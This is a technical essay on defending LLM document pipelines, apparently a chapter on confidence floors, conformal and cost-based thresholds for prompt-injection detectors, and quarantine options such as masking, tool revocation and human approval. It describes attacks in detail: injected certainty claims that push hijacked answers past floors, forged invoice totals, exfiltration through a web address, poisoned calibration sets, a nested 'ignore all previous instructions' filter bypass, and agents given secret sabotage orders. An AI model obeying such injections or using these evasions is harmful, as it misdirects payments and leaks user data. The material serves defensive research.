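Recalibrating a single score does not improve how it ranks answers. Temperature scaling preserves their order, as does Platt scaling with a positive multiplier, and isotonic regression can only merge neighbours into ties. A recalibration function fitted on one kind of document may also fail on another. Derner cites earlier work in which recalibration made calibration worse in about a third of transfers between domains. For example, a reader recalibrated on German invoices may need new labels when the company starts receiving invoices from Portugal.

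### From costs to a floor

With a calibrated confidence, the floor follows from two costs. Let w be the cost of withholding an answer, mostly the time of the person who then reads the invoice, and let L be the cost of passing a wrong one. Passing a right answer costs nothing. An answer with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c, so passing it costs (1 − c) × L on average. The pipeline should pass it when that is no more than w:

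(1 − c) × L ≤ w, which means c ≥ 1 − w / L.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. If withholding an answer has a loss of 1 and passing a wrong one has a loss of 20, the floor is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The answer of 4,180 euros, with a confidence of 0.94, falls just short because passing it has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, while withholding it has a loss of 1.

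The floor depends only on the ratio of the costs, which can differ between answers from the same reader. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. By the rule above, that confidence is high enough if a wrong address costs at most about 3.6 times as much as declining to ship. This may be true for routine documents but probably not for a valuable item. An invoice pipeline could likewise use a higher floor for large payments than for stationery purchases.

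The simple formula assumes that withholding costs the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Derner uses a more general version from what decision theorists call three-way decisions:

floor = (L − w₀) / ((L − w₀) + w₁),

where w₀ is the cost of withholding a wrong answer and w₁ that of withholding a right one. In Derner's table of costs, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2 and asking about a clear one costs 1. The floor between clear and unsafe instructions is then 18/19, or 0.947. When an error costs far more than a review, the exact cost of the review hardly moves the floor.

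Derner compared a calculated rule with a prompt that told the model the costs and let it decide, using six combinations of models and settings. On household instructions, the average cost per item was 0.277 with the rule and 0.573 with the prompt. On instructions from other domains, the rule's average cost was significantly lower for only two of the six combinations. The rule also needed labelled examples and eleven model calls per decision, while the prompt needed no labels and one call, so some operators may prefer the prompt. However, an operator can change a floor in ordinary software without guessing how a model will respond.

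The calculation is only as accurate as the confidence scores it uses. In the table of 1,000 invoices, a floor of 0.95 passes 800 answers. If 95% of them were right, the 40 errors would cost 800, the same as withholding all 800 answers. But only 84% are right, so the 128 errors cost 2,560, and reviewing every invoice would have cost much less. Isotonic recalibration lowers the 0.95 to 0.84, so no answer reaches the floor and the pipeline withholds all 1,000. This is the correct result, because at these costs the reader isn't accurate enough to use unsupervised.

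A coarse score can have the same effect even when the reader is good enough. Derner turns a vote among four options into a probability with (n + ν) / (N + 4ν), where n of N samples agree and ν is set from labelled data. The formula reserves some probability for options that no sample named. With ν = 0.5, ten agreeing samples out of ten score 10.5 / 12 = 0.875. This is the highest possible score for ten samples, so no answer could reach a floor of 0.95. In two of Derner's six combinations, a gate based on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction.

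If each of four fields in a record has a calibrated confidence of 0.95, the chance that all four are right is 0.81 when the errors are independent, and can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95 when they aren't. Lin and colleagues make the same point about agents, where calibrated confidence at each step does not add up to calibrated confidence in the whole run. If one wrong field is enough to cause a wrong payment, a floor of 0.95 on each of the four fields can pass records with as much as a 0.20 chance of causing one.

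### Errors against the share answered

Operators who can't put a price on errors can look at the whole trade-off on a curve, the main tool of what researchers call selective prediction. The curve shows the share of questions the system answers at every possible floor, and the share of those answers that are wrong. The 1,000 invoices give three points on the curve.

| Floor | Share answered | Errors among answers |
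|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 16.0% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 19.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 21.8% |

A perfect ranking would let the system answer 78.2% of the questions without error, while a useless one would leave the error rate near 21.8% however much the pipeline withheld. The curve for this reader is fairly flat, since withholding a fifth of the answers lowers the error rate by only about a quarter. Only a more informative score or a better reader can change the curve. Recalibration changes the confidence value at each floor but not the order of the answers, so the curve stays the same.

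Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used a confidence floor in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, a study of which websites ChatGPT and Google send visitors to. They had GPT-4o label 4,266 web domains by content type and revenue source, and give a confidence for each domain. The analyses of content used only the 3,245 domains at 0.90 or above. To check the labels, one author coded 100 domains without seeing the model's answers.

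| Model's confidence | Domains checked | Same content label | Same revenue label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 79 | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| Under 0.90 | 21 | 61.9% | 90.5% |
| All | 100 | 79.0% | 87.0% |

For content, the floor reduced disagreement from 21% to 16.5% by setting aside about a fifth of the domains. Even when confidence was above 0.90, agreement was well short of 90%, so Shi and colleagues use the score to rank labels, not as a probability. For revenue, the floor didn't help at all. One reason may be that the model gave a single confidence for both labels, which perhaps reflected only the harder one. A reader that gives a single confidence for an amount and a due date could have the same problem.

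Only 21 domains fell below the floor, so the rough 95% interval for the gap in content agreement is wide, from about zero to 44 percentage points. The comparison also relies on one person's judgement, which may be wrong in places. Still, the 100 hand-checked answers show that the same floor can be useful for one field but not for another.

### What a floor does with an injected email

None of the emails so far has contained an attack. A confidence floor might stop some attacks as a side effect, depending on the reader's confidence.

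| Email | Reader sure | Reader unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The answer passes and is usually right | The pipeline withholds it, sometimes needlessly |
| Injected | The answer passes, whether or not the attack worked | The pipeline withholds it |

The floor is useful in the bottom right cell. An injection that partly works can leave a garbled record, such as a total with a bank account number in it. An attacker may also change the total in the text of an email but forget to change it in the table below, so the reader finds both 41,800 and 4,180 euros. If the reader's confidence drops, the pipeline can stop such answers even if it hasn't detected an attack.

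It is uncertain how reliably a reader model's confidence drops when a text misleads it. The closest evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions with the help of retrieved passages, and researchers replace some passages with false ones. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), confidence became more spread out when none of the passages was right, which would help a floor. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), by contrast, models gave wrong answers more confidently after misleading passages than after clean ones. *NOVA* (2026) reports that adding false passages next to the correct one raised the calibration error and lowered the AUROC, and that even irrelevant passages inflated confidence. These experiments used different models and methods, which may explain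 why their results disagree, but a floor tuned on clean documents can't be assumed to work on poisoned ones.

A planted falsehood is even harder to catch when the reader reports it faithfully. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of a set of questions correctly from memory but only 42.0% after reading misleading passages, even though it was prompted to be sceptical of them. Unlike that model, which could answer most of the questions from memory, an invoice reader has no memory of what the supplier is owed. If the attacker writes 41,800 euros everywhere in the email, a well-calibrated reader should report that amount with high confidence, so it passes the floor, just as a forged invoice would.

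### When the injection sets the confidence

An attacker can also try to change the model's stated confidence directly. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested twelve phrases that tell a model how confident to be, such as 0% or 100%. The phrases generally worked when placed in the user's query, often changing the stated confidence a great deal, although models varied. They may also work in an email that the model reads through a tool, because models often treat text in a tool's output much like a user's request.

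Injected text can also shift token probabilities, which might seem safer because the model doesn't write them. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five systems sort news articles into four topics, with a probability for each topic, and added text that named a wrong topic. In one case, a sports article ended with a note claiming that editors had verified it as world news. The answer changed from sports, with a probability of 1.00, to world news, with a probability of 0.80.

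Across five kinds of injected text, hijacked answers tended to have a lower top probability than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on four of the five systems. Yao and colleagues used 100 separate clean articles to set a floor that withholds at most 5% of clean answers. On the three systems they reached through a provider's interface, this floor was between 0.62 and 0.70. Most clean answers were near 1.00, so a hijacked answer at 0.80 ranked below them but still passed.

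They then added one sentence to the note, saying the label was certain and asking for full probability. The table shows how often each note changed the answer to the attacker's topic, and how many of those answers passed the confidence floor.

| System | Plain note: hijacked | Of these, passed | With claim of certainty: hijacked | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
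| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The share that passed with the plain note is uncertain, with 95% intervals that together span 21 to 100%. The effect of the extra sentence is much clearer. Even a statement that the label is certain, without the request for full probability, raised the share that passed to between 67 and 92%.

The higher, cost-based floor of 0.95 would have stopped the plain note's answer, which had a probability of 0.80, though it would also have withheld more clean answers. It would do little against a determined attacker. When Yao and colleagues searched 840 combinations of wording and position for the text that made each system most confident in the wrong topic, the hijacked answers had a median probability of 0.98 to 0.99, so at least half would clear 0.95. On one system, open-bosun, the hijacked answers had higher probabilities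 than the clean ones, so raising the floor would have withheld clean answers first.

Agreement and second opinions failed in the same way. When another model read the article containing the claim of certainty, it chose the attacker's topic for 99 to 100% of the articles that had hijacked the first model. When the same model was asked again in different words, with the options shuffled, it chose the attacker's topic every time. All these sources of confidence depend on models that read the attacker's text. CONSTRUCT's checking model also receives the document, though nobody seems to have tested it against injections.

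Other systems resist much better. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, on 510 cases in which a tool's output contained a malicious request. Jev chose the attacker's action in 1.8% of cases. The rate rose to 3.5% when the attacker could see Jev's probabilities and revise the text up to 24 times. The kind of attack may explain part of the difference. Wu and Lim's injections ask for an action unrelated to the user's task, while a note about an article's topic supplies a false answer to the question the model has to settle. A false total in an invoice is more like the note. But Yao and colleagues never told the models in their tests to ignore instructions in the article, and a reader prompted to do so might do better.

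No published measurement of this kind appears to exist for extracted fields such as amounts and dates. An operator can take this measurement by planting false totals in test invoices, some with a claim of certainty and some without, and counting how many of each clear the floor.

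## How the flag threshold is set

Most companies have thousands of harmless emails in their archives and very few injected ones, so operators usually set the flag threshold using harmless emails alone. They choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and fix the threshold at the attack score that only that share of harmless emails exceeds. They then measure how many attacks the fixed threshold catches.

### From harmless emails to a threshold

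Suppose the company tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1% and has 1,000 harmless emails that were not used to train the detector. It scores them and puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that the detector flags ten of the 1,000. It then keeps the detector and threshold fixed and runs a set of injected emails and a second set of harmless ones through it to measure the rates of missed injections and false alarms.

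The second harmless set is needed because the threshold fits the first one exactly. Liu picked each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless items used in the evaluation, as Jacob and colleagues had done with PromptShield. Liu notes that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

The scores should be for whole emails, since the pipeline flags whole emails and false alarms from single windows add up. Szczepaniak and colleagues' detector flagged nearly all long texts at a threshold of 0.5. They conclude that F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate) at a fixed threshold measures the threshold's position much more than the detector's quality. Even with whole-email scores, a company that calibrates on short messages will get too many false alarms from long contracts, so it may want a separate threshold for them.

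Some researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on a labelled mix of attacks and harmless texts. Akinrele and Gowda averaged F1 over the two classes. The resulting threshold can be quite arbitrary. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 was nearly flat between these values. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the mix. Attacks made up about half of their validation data, a far higher share than an invoice inbox is likely to receive.

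### The conformal threshold

A threshold that exactly 1% of the calibration emails exceed is, on average, very slightly too low for new ones. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn past scores into a guarantee about the next one, corrects for this. With n harmless scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate of α, the operator computes

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and flags a new email only if it scores above the k-th smallest harmless score. For n = 1,000 and α = 1%, the product is 990.99, so k is 991. Nine calibration emails lie above that score instead of ten.

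If the new email is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the joint ranking. The detector flags it only if it takes one of the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. This proof works for any detector and any distribution of scores, and ties can only lower the chance of a false flag. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score to use, so the operator needs at least 1/α − 1 harmless items. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for maintenance agents, gives this minimum as 19 for a rate of 5%.

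Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use an equivalent form. They give each new email a p-value,

p-value = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and flag the email when this is no more than α. If four of the 1,000 harmless emails score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. This is not the probability that the email is an attack, or that it is harmless. It only describes how unusual the score would be for a harmless email.

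One comparison of ordinary and conformal thresholds used phishing and spam, which are easier to collect than injections, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The ordinary threshold came from a labelled validation set and the conformal one from 2,000 legitimate emails.

| Scorer | Ordinary: false alarms | Ordinary: caught | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
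| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

BERT, a small trained classifier, produced 1,176 distinct scores. The two older general models wrote their probabilities as text and used only 11 and 10 distinct values. When that many emails share a score, moving the threshold past it changes the decision for all of them. GPT-4o's scores allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or 1.5%, with apparently nothing in between, so staying under 1% meant losing more than a third of its catches. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 distinct scores and a catch rate of 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%. Breaking ties at random caught 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, so an attacker whose email was flagged could send it again and might get through.

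The guarantee covers false alarms, not misses. A detector that gave every email a random score would satisfy it and catch 1% of attacks. Measuring the catch rate requires a test on actual attacks, and the result holds only for attacks like those in the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a detector that looked well calibrated on mixed traffic but was badly wrong about the injections in it.

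### When later emails differ

The conformal argument assumes that the harmless emails are exchangeable, meaning that swapping calibration emails with later ones wouldn't change the probability of any outcome. This assumption fails if the inbox changes. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, another public collection, the false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% with the collections swapped, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed below 1% in both directions.

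When the distribution of harmless emails changes, the false-alarm rate can rise above its target α, but to no more than α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. With a target of 1%, a distance of only 0.02 could raise the false-alarm rate to 3%.

The way a company collects its harmless emails can also break the assumption. The emails it knows to be harmless are mostly those that someone has already dealt with, so unusual ones may be missing. Worse, some may contain injections that nobody noticed. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 supposedly harmless emails are attacks and have the 20 highest scores. The conformal threshold has nine scores above it, so it falls in the middle of the attacks' scores, and the detector will let through roughly half of all similar attacks. An attacker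 could try to cause this deliberately, and Bista and colleagues call such poisoning a direct threat to their method.

A pipeline could avoid outdated thresholds by adjusting them continuously so that 1% of emails are always flagged. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that this hides any slow change, whatever its cause. If an attacker gradually sends more suspicious emails, the threshold rises with them and the alarm rate stays at 1%. Freezing the threshold and recalibrating at planned times seems safer, although the false-alarm rate may drift in between. A new detector or a reworded judge prompt also requires recalibration, because the old scores no longer apply. An operator who uses a commercial model as the judge should probably treat every provider update the same way.

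### How many harmless emails it takes

Even when nothing changes, the conformal guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn, and the company has just one. With 1,000 harmless emails and a 1% target, the threshold's true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% in about 46% of draws. In 90% of draws, it is between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated the problem for ordinary thresholds. They simulated 1,000 data sets and in each one chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. They propose a stricter rule, which takes the smallest k that satisfies

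Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j) ≤ δ, summed from j = k to n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is an upper bound on the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α, and the operator chooses δ. For 1,000 emails, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the rule gives k = 996. Four harmless emails then lie above the threshold, compared with nine under the conformal rule, so the detector will miss more attacks.

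A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate when a test produces no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless emails is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A company that sees no false alarms in 1,000 harmless emails can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.3%. The table gives the minimum number of harmless items for several rates.

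| Tolerated false-alarm rate | To set a conformal threshold | To support the rate with 95% confidence, given no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A single false alarm raises the numbers in the last column, so a claim of 0.1% needs at least about 3,000 clean items. The items must also be independent, because the company learns little more from 3,000 copies of the same newsletter than from one. Published test sets can be smaller than this. One of Liu's harmless sets has 339 tool outputs, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 0.9%.

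Bista and colleagues found that thresholds based on 100 legitimate emails had an average false-alarm rate of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage points. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having humans review everything until a new system has collected that many. Catch rates are often even less certain because attacks are scarce. The detector that caught 14 of 20 injected emails has a measured catch rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%.

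### Precision when attacks are rare

The false-alarm rate concerns harmless emails, but the person who reviews the flags wants to know how many of them are real. This depends on the base rate, the share of all screened emails that contain an injection. Let π be the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of all emails, a share πc are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless emails that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

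precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds that a flagged email is an attack are (c / f) × π / (1 − π). In the earlier example, c / f was 70% / 2% = 35 and the base rate was one attack for every 50 harmless emails, so the odds were 0.7 and the precision was 41%. With one attack per thousand emails, the odds fall to 35/999 and the precision to 3.4%.

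For half of the flags to be right at that base rate, c / f would have to be 999. A detector that catches 70% of attacks would then need a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, and to confirm that rate, the company would have to test the detector on more than 4,000 harmless emails without a single false alarm.

Shire and Kim calculated how the proportion of attacks affects the precision of their DeBERTa detector. At the same threshold, precision was 0.893 with 90 harmless inputs for every 10 attacks, and 0.070 with 999 harmless inputs for every attack. The first figure implies that c / f, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, is about 75. With 999 harmless inputs per attack, that means about 75 true flags for every 999 false ones, which gives the second figure.

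At low base rates, reviewers spend nearly all their time on false alarms, so small errors in the threshold add a lot of work. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team has to check about 500 legitimate emails a day. If the true rate is 1.5%, it has to check about 750, although the difference between the two rates would be hard to notice in an ordinary test.

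### Correcting a score of 0.99

The base rate also affects what an attack score means. Developers often train detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. Suppose such a detector is calibrated on its training data and gives an email a score of 0.99. In the training data, the odds that a text with this score is an attack are 0.99 / 0.01, or 99 to 1. Since attacks and harmless texts were equally common there, the whole factor of 99 comes from the text.

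By Bayes' rule, the operator can keep this factor and replace the base rate. With one attack per thousand items, the odds before looking at the text are 1/999. After looking at it they are 99/999, or about 0.099, which is a probability of 0.099 / 1.099, or about 0.09. Roughly ten out of eleven emails with a score of 0.99 are therefore harmless. In general,

corrected odds = score / (1 − score) × π / (1 − π) × (1 − π₀) / π₀,

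where π₀ is the share of attacks in the training data. At this base rate, a score has to reach 0.999 before an attack is as likely as not.

The correction assumes that attacks and harmless emails each look the same as they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed. It also assumes that the original score was calibrated, which is often untrue. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so an operator who sets the threshold from harmless emails doesn't need it. An operator does need it to weigh the probability of an attack against how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

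### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Like the confidence floor, the flag threshold can follow from two costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the corrected probability that the email contains an injection. Flagging the email costs (1 − p) × F on average, and letting it through costs p × M. The pipeline should flag it when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

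If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The email with a corrected probability of 0.09 should then be flagged, even though it is probably harmless. A corrected probability of 0.05 corresponds to a score of about 0.98 on the detector's original scale.

M is an average over all missed injections, including those that fail. If a successful attack costs the company 4,180 euros but only one missed injection in fifty succeeds, M is about 84 euros. Isolating the reader limits what a successful injection can do, which lowers M further and justifies a higher flag threshold.

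Liu and Shire and Kim both treat 0.5 as the default for off-the-shelf detectors, and the example configuration for OpenAI's guardrail uses 0.7. The table uses the same rule to show how harmful a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for each default to be correct.

| Threshold | If the score is calibrated for the operator's traffic | If it is calibrated on balanced data and one item in a thousand is an attack |
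|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 time | 999 times |
| 0.7 | 0.43 times | 428 times |

In the first case, the default of 0.7 makes sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss, which is hard to believe of a payment system. In the second, both defaults flag far more than most operators would want. An operator who doesn't know what the score means can't tell whether a default flags too little or too much.

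On the test data used by Jacob and colleagues, raising the threshold of Meta's first Prompt Guard from 0.5 to 0.999 lowered its false-alarm rate only from 2.9% to 1.8%. So many harmless texts scored very close to 1 that the threshold had to be 0.99988 to lower the rate to about 1%.

An operator with an uncalibrated score can still apply the cost rule by counting errors at each threshold. In the example of 1,020 emails, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 caught four more of the 20 attacks and flagged 60 more harmless emails. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one email in a thousand were an attack, the same change would catch 0.2 more attacks on average for the same 60 extra false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 300 times as bad.

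The cost rule's weak point is that it requires the base rate of injections, which is hard to estimate because the attacker decides how many to send and the operator can count only those that somebody discovers. This may be one reason why a fixed false-alarm rate is the more common choice, since the operator needs only harmless emails to set the threshold. Choosing a rate of 1% still involves an unstated judgement about how to weigh missed injections against false alarms.

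### SearchInject

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, set a threshold of this kind for search results. Their pipeline retrieves up to 100 pages for a query, withholds every page whose score exceeds the threshold, and passes the ten highest-ranked remaining pages to the language model. A logistic regression computes the score from five numbers. Three measure the page's relevance to the query, its signs of search spam and its resemblance to an instruction. The other two are relevance multiplied by the spam measure and relevance multiplied by the instruction measure, so that spam and instruction signals can count differently on highly relevant pages.

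Zhou and colleagues started with a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and added four kinds of planted pages, such as a page with the query's words stuffed into its title or a copied abstract with an instruction at the end. They used 655 queries to fit the score, 154 to set the threshold and 300 to test it. On the 154 queries, they looked for the threshold that caught the most planted pages while withholding at most 0.5% of the clean ones. The resulting threshold, 0.973853, withheld 0.498% of the clean pages and caught 80.4% of the planted ones, and they did not change it afterward.

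The table shows the test results for three ranking methods. BM25 ranks pages by matching words, latent semantic analysis (LSA) compares them by patterns of words that occur together, and the hybrid averages the two.

| Ranking method | Planted page among the ten, no threshold | With threshold | Clean pages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Hybrid | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |
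| LSA | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |

The share of clean pages withheld exceeded the 0.5% limit every time. This is unsurprising, since the rule only limits the rate on the calibration pages, and Zhou and colleagues say it guarantees nothing for new ones. Sampling error and real differences between the two sets of queries could both have contributed, but nobody can separate the two because Zhou and colleagues do not report how many clean pages were used for calibration. A page that appears for several queries also counts several times, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

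The effect on ordinary searches was small. NDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the first ten results put relevant pages near the top, fell by at most 0.0018, from 0.6602 to 0.6584 with BM25. The reduction in planted pages was large even after allowing for the number of queries, at 78 percentage points for BM25, with a conservative 95% interval of 63 to 94.

The threshold may be less strict than it looks, because the training gave attacks and clean pages equal weight. If the score were calibrated on such data and one page in a thousand were planted, a score of 0.973853 would correspond to a probability of about 0.036 that the page was planted. That threshold would suit an operator who considers a miss about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. This is only an illustration, since Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the score is calibrated. They also report results for only this threshold,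 so it is unknown how many planted pages a default of 0.5 would have stopped, or how many clean ones it would have withheld.

The experiment used planted pages that were fixed in advance, and all four kinds had already appeared during development. It did not include an attacker who knew about the threshold and could rewrite a page until it passed. It measured which pages reach the model, not whether attacks succeed. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages, the threshold kept 83 from reaching two small language models. However, the automated checks confirmed no case in which either model obeyed a planted instruction, even without the threshold, so there were no confirmed hijacks for the threshold to reduce.

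## What is done with quarantined content

When the injection flag is raised or the confidence falls below the floor, the pipeline must decide how to handle the supplier's email. Its options range from deleting one sentence to stopping the whole payment run. They differ in how much useful information they preserve and in whether they still protect the company when the detector has missed part of an attack.

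### Dropping, cutting and masking

Dropping an item works well if another can take its place. In SearchInject, the next-ranked page fills the gap, so wrongly withholding one page does little harm, but no other document can replace an invoice. Attackers can also exploit this response by posting an obvious injection as a comment on a competitor's product page, which might get the whole page withheld.

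Cutting out only the suspicious passage preserves the rest of the document, such as the total and due date on an invoice that contains a hidden instruction. However, the filter has to find every injection and remove all of it, and deleting text can form a new injection. For example, deleting "ignore all previous instructions" once from "ignore all ignore all previous instructions previous instructions" leaves the same phrase.

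Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the exact condition that such a filter has to meet:

parse(σ(v)) = ⊥ for every text v.

Here σ is the filter, parse returns the instruction the model finds in a text, and ⊥ means it finds none. If the condition holds, the agent behaves like one that never obeys untrusted content. The condition depends on the model as well as the filter, since no filter can help a model that treats every text as an instruction. A filter that relies on a detector with a 70% catch rate doesn't meet it. Dongol suggests passing on only values in a fixed format or, without a proof, using a model trained to ignore instructions in data.

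Masking replaces the text with a placeholder that names the type of content, such as "review" or "advertisement". *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that masks every part of a web page that strangers can write to. The system finds those parts from the page's structure, without checking whether their text looks suspicious, so it hides a cleverly worded injection just as it hides an honest review. Many tasks don't need the hidden text. For example, an agent can sort products by name without reading any reviews.

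The protection depends on labelling the page correctly. On the sites that Nikolić and colleagues labelled by hand, 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted parts. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the page structure, with all text removed so that no injection could influence the labelling. The model missed no untrusted element types on Reddit, but it missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, a site for software projects. Any part it misses can still deliver an injection. In an invoice inbox, the entire email is untrusted, so masking is useful only with a quarantined reader that can answer questions about the hidden text.

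### Asking a person

Holding the email for someone in accounts preserves all the information but takes time. The protection this gives depends on exactly what the person approves. Dongol describes an assistant that may send a message only after its user, Alice, has approved one. In the weaker version, her approval allows one use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An injected instruction can use that approval first to send her private data to the attacker, leaving her own reply unsent.

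In the stronger version, Alice approves the exact message, and the software refuses any other. The injection can then at most cause the approved reply to go out early. An attacker who can time the reply might learn whether the private data matched the approved reply, which is a much smaller leak. For the invoice, the clerk should therefore approve a payment of 4,180 euros to a particular account rather than one use of the payment tool.

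### Continuing with fewer permissions

The pipeline can also revoke some of the acting model's tools before letting it read the email. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to summarize an email, and it has already looked up her account number. The email contains an instruction to open a web address with the account number in it. If the assistant obeys, the attacker can read the number in the web server's log. If the pipeline has revoked the tool for opening web pages, the attempt fails and Alice still gets her summary.

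Dongol proves that such leaks are impossible, however the attacker words the injection, if the pipeline permanently revokes every tool an injection could call at the moment the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof assumes that each injection leads to a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. If the pipeline revokes the tools only after the model has read the content, an injection can act in between and send whatever the agent already has in memory. A pipeline that runs the detector in parallel with the acting model may therefore revoke the tools too late.

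Returning the tools later is also risky, because the email is still in the model's context. Dongol recommends returning them only at the start of a fresh session. The drawback of revoking the tools is that the assistant can't finish any task that needs them. For example, it could file and summarise the supplier's invoice but not pay it.

### Refusing one action or stopping the task

Blocking a single action is milder than revoking a tool. In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing multi-agent systems, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used a monitor that scored how suspicious each action was from 0 to 1. The monitor blocked any action that scored 0.5 or more, and the system told the agent about the block. The monitor blocked at least one legitimate action in 28% of 50 harmless coding tasks. The agents usually tried another way, and the share of issues they resolved did not fall measurably. Retrying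 could also help a hijacked agent, but the monitor still reduced the success rate of agents with secret orders to sabotage the code from 72% to 12%.

Stopping the task prevents further harm but also loses the legitimate work, a problem discussed later under over-refusal. It can also reveal information. If the pipeline tells the sender that it blocked a suspected injection, an attacker learns that this wording failed and can try another. In Dongol's example, an injection requests a tool that the user may or may not have enabled, and a visible error message reveals this private setting. It therefore seems wise to record refusals in a log that outsiders can't see and to send outsiders a neutral reply or none.

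### When no verdict arrives

A detector may time out, or a judge may write a paragraph instead of yes or no. A pipeline that fails open then lets the text through, while one that fails closed withholds it. PromptShield fails open when a reply is malformed, and so does Zeph when its isolated reader fails. An attacker may be able to cause the failure, for instance with an email long enough to make the detector time out. Failing closed would withhold that email, but it also means that an outage at the detector's provider holds up every invoice.

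*Canary*, a gate from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, screens material such as changes to software packages before a more capable agent reads it. Three language models without tools each read the material and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". Ordinary software counts the answers. Two "harmful" votes block the material, and two "harmless" votes let it through. The gate fails closed, so any other result also blocks the material, such as one vote each way and a garbled third answer.

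A written policy defines what counts as harmful. In one example, a package change contains a note telling AI reviewers to call the package safe and a script that runs during installation. The note is the reason to block the change under the policy for prompt injection, while the script is the reason under the policy for malicious packages. An operator can therefore change the policy to look for a different kind of harm without rebuilding the gate.

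GitHub Next tested the gate on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs.

| Detectors | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with GPT-5 mini as the third model | 4 | 3 |

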